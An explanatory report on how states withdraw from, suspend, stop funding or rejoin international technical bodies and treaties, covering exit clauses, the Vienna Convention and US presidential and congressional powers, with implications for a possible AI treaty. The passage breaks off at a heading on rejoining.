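# Leaving and Rejoining International Technical Bodies, and What It Means for AI Treaties

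## What technical bodies do, and the ways a state can stop taking part

International technical bodies are organisations in which states agree on common standards, assess scientific evidence, or check that governments keep their agreements. One allocates radio frequencies, and another sends inspectors to account for nuclear material. All depend on consent. A state joins, sends delegates and usually helps fund the body, and it can later leave, stop sending delegates or stop paying.

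The most prominent recent cases come from the United States. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties. In late September his government notified the Council of Europe that it would also leave the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), which monitors how its members fight corruption. The United States had taken part since 2000, and only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (Lee, 2026).

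People who want international rules for advanced AI often use technical bodies as models, and some want a treaty with its own inspectors. The value of such a treaty would depend partly on how easily a major power could leave and what would happen if it later wanted to rejoin.

### Three kinds of body

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a standard-setting body in Geneva, allocates bands of the radio spectrum, works on technical standards for telecommunication networks, and registers the frequencies and satellite orbits that countries use so that their stations do not interfere with each other. States are its full members. Companies and other organisations can join as "Sector Members", which may chair technical meetings and help adopt recommendations, but the ITU constitution reserves the governing conference for states, where each has one vote.

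The union's recommendations are voluntary, but its two sets of regulations, one on radio and one on international telecommunications, bind every member state. A state must consent to each revision of the regulations, though signing a revision and then staying silent for 36 months counts as consent. Governments kept their military radio installations largely outside the rules. Each member chooses how many units of the budget it will pay for, but it may normally cut a larger contribution by no more than 15 per cent from one four-yearly conference to the next. A dissatisfied member can therefore lawfully, if slowly, reduce its payments without leaving.

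Some standard-setting bodies do not have states as members. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) admits one national standards institute per country, and its standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. The American member is a private non-profit organisation, so the US government has no ISO membership that a president could end.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to give policymakers regular assessments of climate science (IPCC, 2024). Its members are 195 governments. According to the IPCC's account of its structure, they meet at least once a year, decide by consensus on the budget and the outline of each report, and approve the finished reports, which are written by volunteer scientists. The reports are not binding. They may describe the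 effects of different policies, but they "do not tell policymakers what actions to take" (IPCC, 2021).

The IPCC says it receives regular contributions from its two parent organisations, voluntary contributions from governments, and help in kind, such as hosting for the units that support its authors. Most larger organisations have assessed contributions, which are shares of the budget that members must pay. Governments owe the IPCC no such share, so they cannot fall into arrears with it.

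The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known verification body. Its member states share its administrative and inspection costs on a scale modelled on the UN's. The IAEA Statute gives its inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material. When they find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights. It has no other means of forcing compliance.

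The IAEA can inspect a state only if the state has agreed to inspections, either for a particular project or under a separate agreement. Joining the agency is not enough. For most countries, the separate agreement follows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, so a state could leave the agency and still have to admit its inspectors.

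### Treaties, bodies and political commitments

A treaty is a set of duties between states, and the body that serves it is an organisation with staff, a budget and meetings. News reports often use the same name for both, but a state can leave either one and stay in the other.

The United States is leaving two climate treaties and a separate scientific body, each in its own step. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) requires states to report their emissions, among other things. Only parties to the Convention can join the second treaty, the Paris Agreement of 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the separate body, and its assessments inform the negotiations under both treaties. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), the American exit from Paris took effect on 27 January 2026, and the exit from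 the Convention is due in 2027. The departure from the IPCC has no such date because there is no treaty membership to end.

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, whose research on exits appears on the politics site Good Authority, use a still narrower definition. They count a body as a formal intergovernmental organisation only if it has at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. This excludes the G7, which is an informal club, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, which had two parties and no headquarters. Six of the 66 exits that Trump announced in January 2026 were from organisations that meet the definition. Any claim about how often states leave therefore depends heavily on which bodies it includes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also exclude the Paris Agreement as an "executive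 agreement". That is a fair choice for a dataset, but the label is confusing because it describes how an American president joined without a Senate vote. Internationally, Paris is a treaty, with a withdrawal clause that requires a year's notice.

Political commitments, unlike treaties, are declarations or arrangements that states do not intend to be legally binding. Much of what governments have agreed about AI so far takes this form. A government does not have to give notice to leave a political commitment. It can announce that it no longer supports the text, or it can stop acting on it without saying so, in which case the other signatories may take a while to notice.

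### The ways to stop taking part

Governments use the word "withdrawal" loosely, as the January memorandum shows. Trump declared it contrary to American interests to "remain a member of, participate in, or otherwise provide support to" the listed organisations (Los Angeles Times, *Trump withdraws U.S. from 66 international organizations and treaties*, 2026). A state can stop any one of these three things while continuing the others. For UN entities, the memorandum defines withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law" (Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the climate exits, 2026). A state can stop both participating and funding and still legally be a member.

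Strictly speaking, a state withdraws when it formally ends its own membership of a body or treaty. Lawyers also call withdrawal from a treaty denunciation. The state sends a written notice to the organisation or to the depositary (the government or official who keeps the treaty's papers). The withdrawal often takes effect only after a notice period, which is one year at the ITU. The IAEA Statute sets no waiting period, but a state that leaves still owes its contribution for that year. The United States government is the Statute's depositary, so it would have to address its own notice of withdrawal to itself.

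During the notice period, the state remains a member with all its duties, and it may retract (cancel) its notice. A state that becomes a member again after its withdrawal has taken effect is rejoining, which can be much harder.

Other members can also suspend or expel a state. Suspension temporarily halts some or all of a member's rights. The IAEA can suspend a state that has persistently violated its Statute, by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. Expulsion is meant to be permanent, though few expulsions have been. Governments and organisations use the two words interchangeably, and Russia's removal from the Council of Europe in 2022 has been called both. A state can also suspend its own participation in a treaty by declaring that it will temporarily stop carrying it out, as Russia did with New START in 2023.

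The remaining ways need no formal act. Withholding means staying a member while refusing to pay all or part of the assessed contribution. The unpaid amounts build up as arrears, and a member that owes two years' worth of contributions loses its vote at both the ITU and the IAEA.

A state can also stop attending, as the United States did at the IPCC long before it announced its withdrawal. American officials missed the panel's meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025, the first U.S. absence since the panel was founded in 1988, and then the next one in Lima that October. Carbon Brief found no American contribution to the 2025 budget and no government nominations for the next round of reports, though 55 authors from American institutions joined the writing teams through other channels. Scientists described this as a de facto withdrawal, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate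 change*.

The formal announcement changed very little. The IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the WMO, "with or without a formal announcement". If so, the United States could return by sending a delegation to the next meeting.

Finally, some treaties have a fixed term, and the parties can let it run out. New START ended this way in February 2026. Neither side had to give notice, and both sides' obligations ended at the same time.

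| Step | Who decides | Is notice needed? | What duties remain | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal (denunciation) | The state | Usually, in writing | All until it takes effect; afterwards, typically, debts and contracts from the time of membership | Rejoin under the rules for joining |
| Retracting a notice | The state that gave it | Yes, before the withdrawal takes effect | All; membership never lapses | Give a new notice |
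| Suspension by the body | The other members, usually by vote | None from the state | Usually most of them; the state loses rights such as its vote | The members lift it, often on conditions |
| Suspension by the state | The state | Depends on the treaty | The treaty stays in force, but the state stops carrying out some or all of it | Resume compliance |
| Expulsion | The other members | None from the state | Membership duties end | Apply for readmission |
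| Withholding | The state | No | All, including the unpaid contribution | Pay the arrears |
| Staying away | The state | No | All, including any contribution due | Turn up again |
| Letting a fixed-term treaty expire | The parties, any one of which can refuse to prolong it | No | None under the treaty | Negotiate a new treaty |

States mix these steps, and the formal one may come last. The United States had in effect left the UNFCCC about a year before any written notice of withdrawal. By the time Trump announced the exit, his government had stopped paying its budget contributions and had sent no delegation to the 2025 meetings. Paul Watkinson, a former French climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the United States had in some ways already suspended its participation, and that a formal exit would not change what it was likely to do.

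### Exit and voice

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and loyalty makes them try voice for longer. The distinction is less clear for states. A member that withholds money is using voice, one that stays away gives up its voice but remains a member, and a threat to leave can itself be a form of voice. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in Good Authority that a wish to negotiate change lay behind two-thirds of withdrawals from formal organisations. That figure is probably rough, because motives are hard to classify and governments have good reason to present a departure as leverage. Still, it suggests that many states give notice in order to start a negotiation, and the notice period then also gives them time to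 bargain.

### Two senses of "reversible"

Calling treaty membership "reversible" can mean that a state can leave after joining, or that it can rejoin after leaving. An agreement can be reversible in one sense and barely so in the other.

A state that wants to leave the ITU must wait a year, but any UN member can join by depositing a document, without a vote by the existing members. A state can leave the IAEA simply by giving written notice, but to join it needs a recommendation from the Board and the approval of the General Conference. A former member would presumably go through the same procedure. A state cannot rejoin a treaty that has expired.

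Rejoining also doesn't restore everything a state lost by leaving. The IPCC plans to finish its current round of reports by late 2029. If the United States stayed away until then and returned the following year, it could take its seat again, but other governments would already have settled the wording of every report in that round. The loss can be more serious in verification. Inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where controlled material and equipment are. If a state shuts inspectors out and later readmits them, they still have to work out what happened while they were gone.

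## The legal right to leave

Most treaties contain a clause on how a party may leave. If a treaty has none, lawyers turn to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how states make, interpret and end treaties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. It also applies only to treaties made after it came into force in 1980, and the constitutions of the main UN agencies are older. Governments and courts nevertheless treat many of the convention's rules as customary law, which binds states because they consistently act on it and accept it as law.

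### The default rules

Under Article 54, a party can leave a treaty by following its exit terms or, however strict those terms are, at any time with the consent of all the other parties. A state that does neither and simply announces its departure remains a party, as the law professor Laurence Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* (2012), and it may be in breach once it stops carrying out its duties.

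Article 56 covers treaties that have no exit clause. A party may leave such a treaty only if the parties evidently meant to allow it, or if a right to leave "may be implied by the nature of the treaty". The departing party must give at least twelve months' notice.

The phrase about the treaty's nature is vague because the drafters disagreed. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that prepared the Convention, considered two proposals. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed a presumption that a treaty without an exit clause lasts until all its parties agree to end it, except for treaties such as alliances and trade agreements. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock proposed sorting treaties by subject. States could leave trade treaties, alliances, agreements on technical co-operation and the founding treaties of international organisations, but peace treaties, boundary treaties and disarmament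 treaties would bind them indefinitely. The final text adopts neither proposal. Under Waldock's, it would be unclear whether states could leave an AI agreement without an exit clause, since some lawyers would call it technical co-operation and others disarmament.

North Korea tested the rule in 1997 by announcing that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, concluded that no party could leave it. The Committee inferred that the drafters had left out an exit clause on purpose, because they had put one in the covenant's optional protocol. It also argued that the rights in the covenant belong to the people of a country, whatever their government decides. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result through Article 54, under which North Korea needed the consent of all the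 other parties. Denmark, for one, refused. In 2000 North Korea sent the Committee an overdue report, and it took part in the report's examination the following year.

In 1971 Senegal renounced two conventions on the law of the sea, arguing that they favoured richer countries, and the United Kingdom refused to accept that it had the right to do so. Helfer finds state practice divided, and lawyers still disagree about whether Article 56 reflects customary law.

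A state may also claim that the world has changed too much for the treaty to bind it. Article 62 allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were "an essential basis" of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Courts have applied these conditions strictly. Hungary tried to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, citing the end of communism and new environmental knowledge, but the International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997.

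Once a state has left lawfully, Article 70 releases it from future duties but not from what it already owes, including debts and responsibility for earlier breaches. Trinidad and Tobago's exit from the American Convention on Human Rights took effect in May 1999, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights ruled that it could still hear complaints about anything the government had done before then. Withdrawal also doesn't free a state from rules that bind it independently of the treaty, such as customary law.

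### The main kinds of exit clause

The most common withdrawal clause requires only advance notice, usually six or twelve months. Most treaties do not require a reason, and Helfer describes the typical notice as a letter of two or three paragraphs.

UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, has a clause of this kind. A member may leave by writing to the Director-General, and the notice takes effect "on 31 December of the year following that during which the notice was given". UNESCO's original constitution had no exit clause. The United States successfully proposed adding one after Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland walked out in the 1950s, as Helfer recounts in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). The United States has since used the clause three times.

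The latest American notice shows how the clause works. On 22 July 2025 the State Department announced that it had told UNESCO that day of its decision to leave. According to TRT World, its reasons included the admission of Palestine as a member in 2011 and a "globalist, ideological agenda". Because the notice was given in 2025, the exit takes effect on 31 December 2026, just over seventeen months later. Until then the United States can retract the notice.

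A withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect on the last day of the year after the one in which notice is given, so the length of the wait depends on when the letter arrives. The United States could have waited until 31 December 2025 to give notice and still left on the same day, 31 December 2026. Giving notice one day later would have delayed the exit to the end of 2027. If a president gives notice in the last year of a term, the exit takes effect at the end of the successor's first year, which gives the successor more than eleven months to retract the notice.

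The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, has a longer notice period of two years, and a withdrawal takes effect only if the member has by then "fulfilled all financial obligations arising out of its membership". Unpaid debt therefore prevents a member from leaving the ILO, whereas a member can leave UNESCO while still owing it money. A state that leaves the ILO remains bound by any labour conventions it has ratified, for the periods set in those conventions.

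Some treaties bar exit for an initial period. Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and must then wait another year to leave. President Trump announced the first American exit on 1 June 2017. The agreement had been in force since 4 November 2016, so he could not give notice until 4 November 2019, and the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that he lost. His successor rejoined within weeks of taking office.

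A state could get round the initial bar by leaving the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, because Article 28 treats any state that leaves the Convention as having left Paris too. The Convention has the same three-year bar, but it had expired for the United States in the 1990s. Trump could therefore have left both treaties in 2018 by giving a year's notice under the Convention. He chose to stay in the Convention, which kept the United States in Paris for two more years.

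The three years appear to restart for a state that rejoins, since Article 28 counts them from the agreement's entry into force "for a Party". The United States rejoined in February 2021, so its second period ended about eleven months before Trump gave notice again in January 2025. On this reading, a government that rejoined in 2029 could commit its country until 2033.

Arms-control treaties usually require a party to give a reason for leaving. The standard form is the extraordinary-events clause, best known from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A party may leave the NPT if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty ..." of its country. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) mistakenly gives the notice period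 as six months. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, required six months' notice.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's withdrawal clause has almost the same wording as the NPT's, and requires 90 days' notice. The words "if it decides" in both treaties let the state that wants to leave judge for itself whether the events are extraordinary enough. Neither treaty gives the Security Council the power to refuse, so it can only use the powers it already has under the UN Charter. The clause does make the government put a reason in writing, which others can dispute, as they did when North Korea left the NPT.

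A few treaties block exit during war. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has an extraordinary-events clause and requires twelve months' notice. If the departing state is "a party to an armed conflict" when the twelve months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 have a similar rule, because a state is most tempted to abandon the laws of war while it is fighting.

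The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 shows the strength and limits of such a rule. A state must give six months' notice to leave, and its withdrawal cannot take effect while it is in an armed conflict. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice because they feared a Russian attack, and the rule did not stop them because they were not yet at war. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave. It declared instead that it was suspending the convention, a step the convention does not provide for.

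Investment treaties also make leaving slow, because many of them continue to protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after they end. The period is twenty years under the Energy Charter Treaty.

| Treaty | Notice period | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | None | The year's contribution remains due |
| ITU constitution | 1 year | None |
| UNESCO constitution | Until 31 December of the following year, so between 12 and 24 months | Debts survive the exit |
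| ILO constitution | 2 years | The member must first have paid what it owes |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year | No notice during the first three years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Statement of extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Statement of extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Statement of extraordinary events |
| New START | 3 months | Statement of extraordinary events |
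| Nuclear ban treaty | 12 months, or longer during armed conflict | Statement of extraordinary events |
| Mine Ban Convention | 6 months, or longer during armed conflict | Full explanation of reasons |
| Geneva Conventions | 1 year, or longer during armed conflict | None |
| Treaty with no exit clause (Article 56) | At least 12 months | The state must show that a right to leave exists |

The notice periods are shortest where a sudden exit would do the most damage. A state must give two years' notice to leave the ILO, but only three months' notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments probably prefer this because they could not easily accept being bound for years by limits on their weapons while a rival was arming.

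### Does an exit clause weaken the promise?

Supporters of exit clauses usually defend them as insurance. Governments negotiate without knowing how a treaty will turn out, and they join only if they expect to gain more than they lose. According to Helfer, an easy exit limits what a state loses if the treaty goes badly, so more states will join, and those that do may accept more demanding obligations than they otherwise would.

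Suppose, for example, that a government sees a 70 per cent chance that a treaty will bring it a gain of 10 and a 30 per cent chance of a loss of 30. The expected result is 7 minus 9, or −2, so it stays out. If it can leave when things go badly, limiting the loss to 10, the expected result is 7 minus 3, or +4, so it joins.

The objection is that every other party can leave too. A state that expects its partners to leave when the treaty becomes inconvenient has less reason to spend money on complying. If that caution shrinks the gain from 10 to 4, the expected result falls to 2.8 minus 3, or −0.2, and the government stays out after all. Helfer takes this objection seriously, and adds that a strict exit clause, or a ban on leaving, can help during negotiations by deterring states that are not serious about complying.

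The usual compromise is a notice period. A state can leave, but it stays bound until the period ends, which gives its partners time to adjust. In *Exit, No Exit*, Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau (2010) examined whether treaties follow this pattern, using a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of treaties registered by governments. According to Helfer's summary, 60 per cent had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

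Their work on notice periods covers 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. These are presumably the ones with an exit clause, since 86 is 61 per cent of 142. They found longer notice periods where the parties faced an enforcement problem, meaning each had an incentive to cheat while the others complied. Finke calculates that four months' notice would put a treaty at only the 28th percentile of the 86, so roughly seven in ten have longer periods. The NPT requires only three months, even though the temptation to cheat on a nuclear treaty is considerable.

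Most of the 142 agreements have only two parties, and a bilateral treaty ends when one side leaves, so the sample is a weak guide to large organisations. More importantly, it shows only what negotiators wrote into treaties, not whether anyone joined because of an exit clause. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90 per cent.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) compares the exit terms of 619 environmental agreements with the record of which states signed them, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. States were also more likely to sign if they had often accepted the same type of clause before. The researchers suggest that officials who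 advise on treaties tend to favour wording they already know.

This evidence supports notice periods more than easy exit. States seem to prefer a slower exit that also binds their partners, whereas they should prefer the quickest one if insurance were all that mattered. The study mostly measures signatures, which do not yet commit a state to the treaty, though it uses ratifications as a check. It also does not measure how demanding the agreements were. The claim that exit clauses lead states to accept more demanding duties is plausible but still largely theoretical.

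Some theory points the other way. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, an economics working paper, models governments that are unsure what domestic policies they will want in future. When the depth of an agreement affects the chance that someone will leave, the possibility of exit makes it best to start with less co-operation. The best agreement always falls short of full co-operation but is deep enough that someone might leave it. However, "exit" in this model means a state going back on its agreement, which it can do with or without an exit clause, so deleting the clause would not remove the problem.

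States also don't seem eager to leave treaties that allow withdrawal. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but they came from only 191 treaties, about 3.5 per cent of the 5,416 registered in that period. He left out treaties without an exit clause, so his count can't show whether having one makes withdrawal more likely.

A withdrawal clause at least brings a state's departure into the open. Without one, a government that wants to leave a treaty may do so anyway, or it may stay and quietly cheat, which is harder to detect and respond to.

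### The World Health Organization, which has no exit clause

Some members of the World Health Organization (WHO) have left without any right to do so, and another had reserved a right to leave but did not clearly meet its conditions.

In February 1949, less than a year after WHO began work, the Soviet Union told the organization it was leaving. The Ukrainian and Byelorussian Soviet republics, which were separate members, left with it. The Soviet government complained that WHO was doing too little and spending too much on administration. By 1950 six more communist states had followed. WHO replied that its constitution made no provision for leaving, and it kept all nine on its books as inactive members.

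The Soviet Union returned to WHO in 1957, and most of its allies did so around the same time or within a few years. The Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics stayed inactive until the Soviet Union had broken up. The returning states accepted WHO's view that they had never left and had only stopped taking part for a while. They also paid part of the contributions that had built up in their absence.

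Some scholars take this as evidence that customary law forbids leaving an organisation that has no exit clause. Helfer concludes instead that if states will leave regardless, forbidding exit may not be a good way to keep them co-operating. Both readings fit the facts. The fiction had practical advantages for WHO, because the Soviet Union could return without applying for membership and WHO recovered some of its money, but it did not keep the Soviet Union participating in the meantime.

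In the joint resolution of June 1948 that authorised American membership, Congress noted that WHO's constitution had no exit clause and said that the United States "reserves its right to withdraw from the Organization on a one-year notice", on the condition that its financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". WHO's assembly of member states accepted the United States on these terms that July. The American right to leave therefore rests on terms that the other members accepted, including the payment condition, rather than on the uncertain words of Article 56.

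President Trump first used this right in July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. His notice to the UN Secretary-General, the depositary of WHO's constitution, was to take effect on 6 July 2021. President Biden retracted it by letter on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, as the Vienna Convention allows. The United States therefore remained a member without needing anyone's agreement. If the notice period had been six months, the United States would already have left by then.

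On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order that announced a new withdrawal and revoked Biden's 2021 letter, as if to revive the old notice. If that had worked, the United States might have claimed that much of its one-year notice period had already run. The UN counted a full year from a new letter. Ahmad (2025), in *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision*, reported two days after the date of that letter that the exit was due in January 2026.

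On 22 January 2026 the American government declared it had left the World Health Organization (WHO). It had not paid its assessed contributions for 2024 and 2025, which press reports put at about $260 million, and it denied that it had to pay before leaving. WHO said it regretted the decision and that the notice raised issues for its Executive Board to consider in February and its assembly in May.

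The 1948 wording does not make clear whether payment is a condition of leaving. The ILO's constitution explicitly makes it one, but Congress wrote only that the United States would meet its obligations, which could be a condition or a separate promise. Congress also mentioned only the "current fiscal year", without saying whether that meant the year of the notice or the year of the exit. The 2024 contribution seems to fall outside both. Either way, under the rule in Article 70, leaving does not cancel the debt.

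If payment was a condition, the United States did not meet it and is arguably still a member that has stopped attending, as the Soviet Union was in the 1950s. WHO can't make it pay or attend either way. The difference would matter if a later president wanted to return. An inactive member could resume its seat and negotiate over the arrears, while a former member would have to rejoin and attach a new condition if it wanted to keep a clear right to leave.

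Argentina is in a weaker legal position. Its president announced in February 2025 that it would leave WHO as well, but it had not reserved a right to withdraw when it joined. It has to argue that the nature of WHO's constitution implies such a right, or hope that the other members accept its departure.

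## Who decides within a state to leave or to rejoin

Other governments treat a notice of withdrawal as valid if it comes from someone who can speak for the state. For the United States, that means the president, the secretary of state or a person one of them has authorised (Taheran 2023, *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*). Domestic law determines whether that person had the right to decide alone, and American lawyers disagree about what it allows, both for leaving and for rejoining.

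### How the United States joins agreements

The Constitution lets the president make treaties with the Senate's advice and consent, which requires a two-thirds vote of the senators present. This vote permits the president to ratify the treaty but does not itself ratify it, so the president can do so at once, years later or never. American lawyers reserve the word "treaty" for agreements that go through this procedure, although other agreements can be just as binding on the country under international law. The Senate approves few contested treaties. From 2001 to 2010 it approved only one against any recorded dissent, according to *Rejoining Treaties* (2020), an article by Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania.

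Congress can instead authorise an agreement by an ordinary act or joint resolution, which needs a majority in each house. In practice, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators, because a minority can otherwise block them by filibuster. Lawyers call the result a congressional-executive agreement. The United States joined WHO, UNESCO and the ILO this way. Most major trade agreements also go through both houses, as did SALT I, the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons.

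Presidents have ended and restored congressional-executive agreements on their own. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its legal opinions, concluded in 2018 that the president could lawfully leave the North American Free Trade Agreement (Klehm 2020, *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations*). The United States has also left the ILO and UNESCO and later rejoined both without a new act of Congress. On that precedent, a later president could probably rejoin WHO under the 1948 joint resolution.

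Some agreements rest on the president's own authority. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement in 2016 without a specific vote in Congress, so Trump could withdraw and Biden could rejoin on their own authority. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, so Trump could abandon it in 2018 without asking Congress. Biden didn't need a Senate vote to restore the deal, but he needed Iran's agreement, and the talks failed.

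Ending an agreement does not repeal the laws that Congress passed to carry it out. Only Congress can repeal them, as the law professor Curtis Bradley notes in *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Congress sometimes writes a law so that it lapses with the agreement, as it has with some trade legislation. Without such a provision, a president who leaves an agreement may still have to enforce its rules at home.

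### How presidents came to end treaties alone

The US Constitution contains no rule on ending treaties. In 1798, as the country moved towards war with France, Congress passed a law declaring four French treaties no longer binding. Congress has not ended a treaty that way since. For most of the nineteenth century, it authorised or instructed the president to give notice of termination, and presidents complied. When Congress voted to end an arrangement with Britain over the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that "Congress have spoken their will upon the subject". This history comes from *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress.

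President McKinley broke with this practice in 1899, when his administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking Congress. Executive-branch lawyers remained cautious, and a 1909 memorandum described joint action with Congress as the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Exits by the president alone became common under Franklin Roosevelt and were the norm by the end of the twentieth century.

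Supporters of presidential power compare treaties with appointments. The Senate must confirm a cabinet secretary, but the president can dismiss one without its consent. Opponents compare treaties with statutes, because the Constitution calls both "the supreme Law of the Land" and a president can't repeal a statute alone. Supporters answer that the phrase only means that treaties override state law. They add that the president takes the last step in joining a treaty, whereas Congress can pass a statute over a veto.

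The dispute reached the Supreme Court once, in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had decided to recognise the government in Beijing and end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him over the treaty. A trial court ruled that he needed the approval of Congress or the Senate to end it, but an appeals court ruled that he did not. The Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right.

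The six justices who voted to dismiss the case did not agree on why. Four of them, in an opinion by William Rehnquist, said this was a political question, which the president and Congress must settle between themselves. Lewis Powell thought that courts could decide such a dispute, but that this one came too early because Congress had taken no formal step against the exit. If it had, he wrote, "it would be the duty of this Court to resolve the issue". Thurgood Marshall gave no reason for his vote. Of the other three justices, only William Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision, on the narrow ground that presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise.

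The Supreme Court has never held that a president, acting alone, may withdraw the United States from a treaty. But Carter's termination of the defense treaty with Taiwan stood, and presidents have ended dozens more treaties since, usually without much protest.

### Whether Congress can forbid an exit

Bradley accepts that this practice has given presidents the power to leave, but argues that Congress can still limit it. He relies on a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, written after President Truman seized the country's steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has taken no position, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden it. In the last case, the president can act only if the power is exclusively presidential. Congress mostly stayed silent as presidents developed the practice of leaving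 treaties, so in Bradley's view their power to do so falls in the uncertain category. Congress could restrict it by statute, and the Senate could do so by attaching a condition when it approves a treaty.

The Justice Department disagrees. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argues that the president carries out treaties and is the only official who speaks for the country abroad. On this view, a president who invokes an exit clause is carrying out the treaty by using a right it gives the United States, and Congress cannot even make the president wait before withdrawing. The opinion binds the executive branch in practice, though not Congress or the courts, and it seems to be the first in which the department publicly claimed that this power belongs exclusively to the president. The claim looks historically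 weak, because for over a century presidents took instructions from Congress on withdrawing from treaties.

The opinion concerned the Treaty on Open Skies, under which 34 countries allowed one another to fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the secretaries of state and defense to notify four of its committees at least 120 days before the government gave notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration informed Congress on 22 May 2020 and gave notice under the treaty the same day. The treaty required six months' notice, so the exit took effect on 22 November. Some members complained, but Congress took no formal action.

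If the administration had waited the 120 days from 22 May, it could not have given notice until 19 September, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021. By then Biden would have been president for two months and could have retracted the notice.

Congress went further over NATO. Section 1250A of the defence authorisation act for 2024 forbids the president to suspend, denounce or leave the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. It also bars the use of federal money for an exit and requires the president to give the foreign affairs committees 180 days' notice. The Congressional Research Service believes it is the first statute to prohibit a president from unilaterally leaving a treaty. Marco Rubio, now Trump's secretary of state, was one of its two sponsors.

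Trump has said he could leave NATO anyway, according to The Week's *Trump probably can't quit NATO but he can wreck it*. On 1 April 2026 he told reporters he was "absolutely" considering it, but he did not announce a withdrawal in his address to the nation that evening, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026).

If he did give notice, a court would be more likely to hear the case than it was in 1979, because there is now a statute of the kind Powell found missing. In 2012, in a case about passports for Americans born in Jerusalem, the Supreme Court also held that judges must decide whether a statute limiting the president's foreign-affairs powers is constitutional. But when the same dispute came back in 2015, the Court struck down the passport statute because it found that only the president has the power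 to recognise foreign governments.

Someone would also have to be entitled to sue. American courts hear only plaintiffs who have personally suffered a specific injury, and in 2002 a judge dismissed a case by members of the House over the exit from the ABM Treaty partly for this reason. A suit authorised by the whole House or Senate would be more likely to succeed. An early version of the NATO statute included a procedure for authorising one, but the final version did not. Congress has therefore forbidden the exit without settling who could enforce the ban. Other governments would probably accept the president's notice as valid.

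### Whether a president can rejoin on the Senate's old vote

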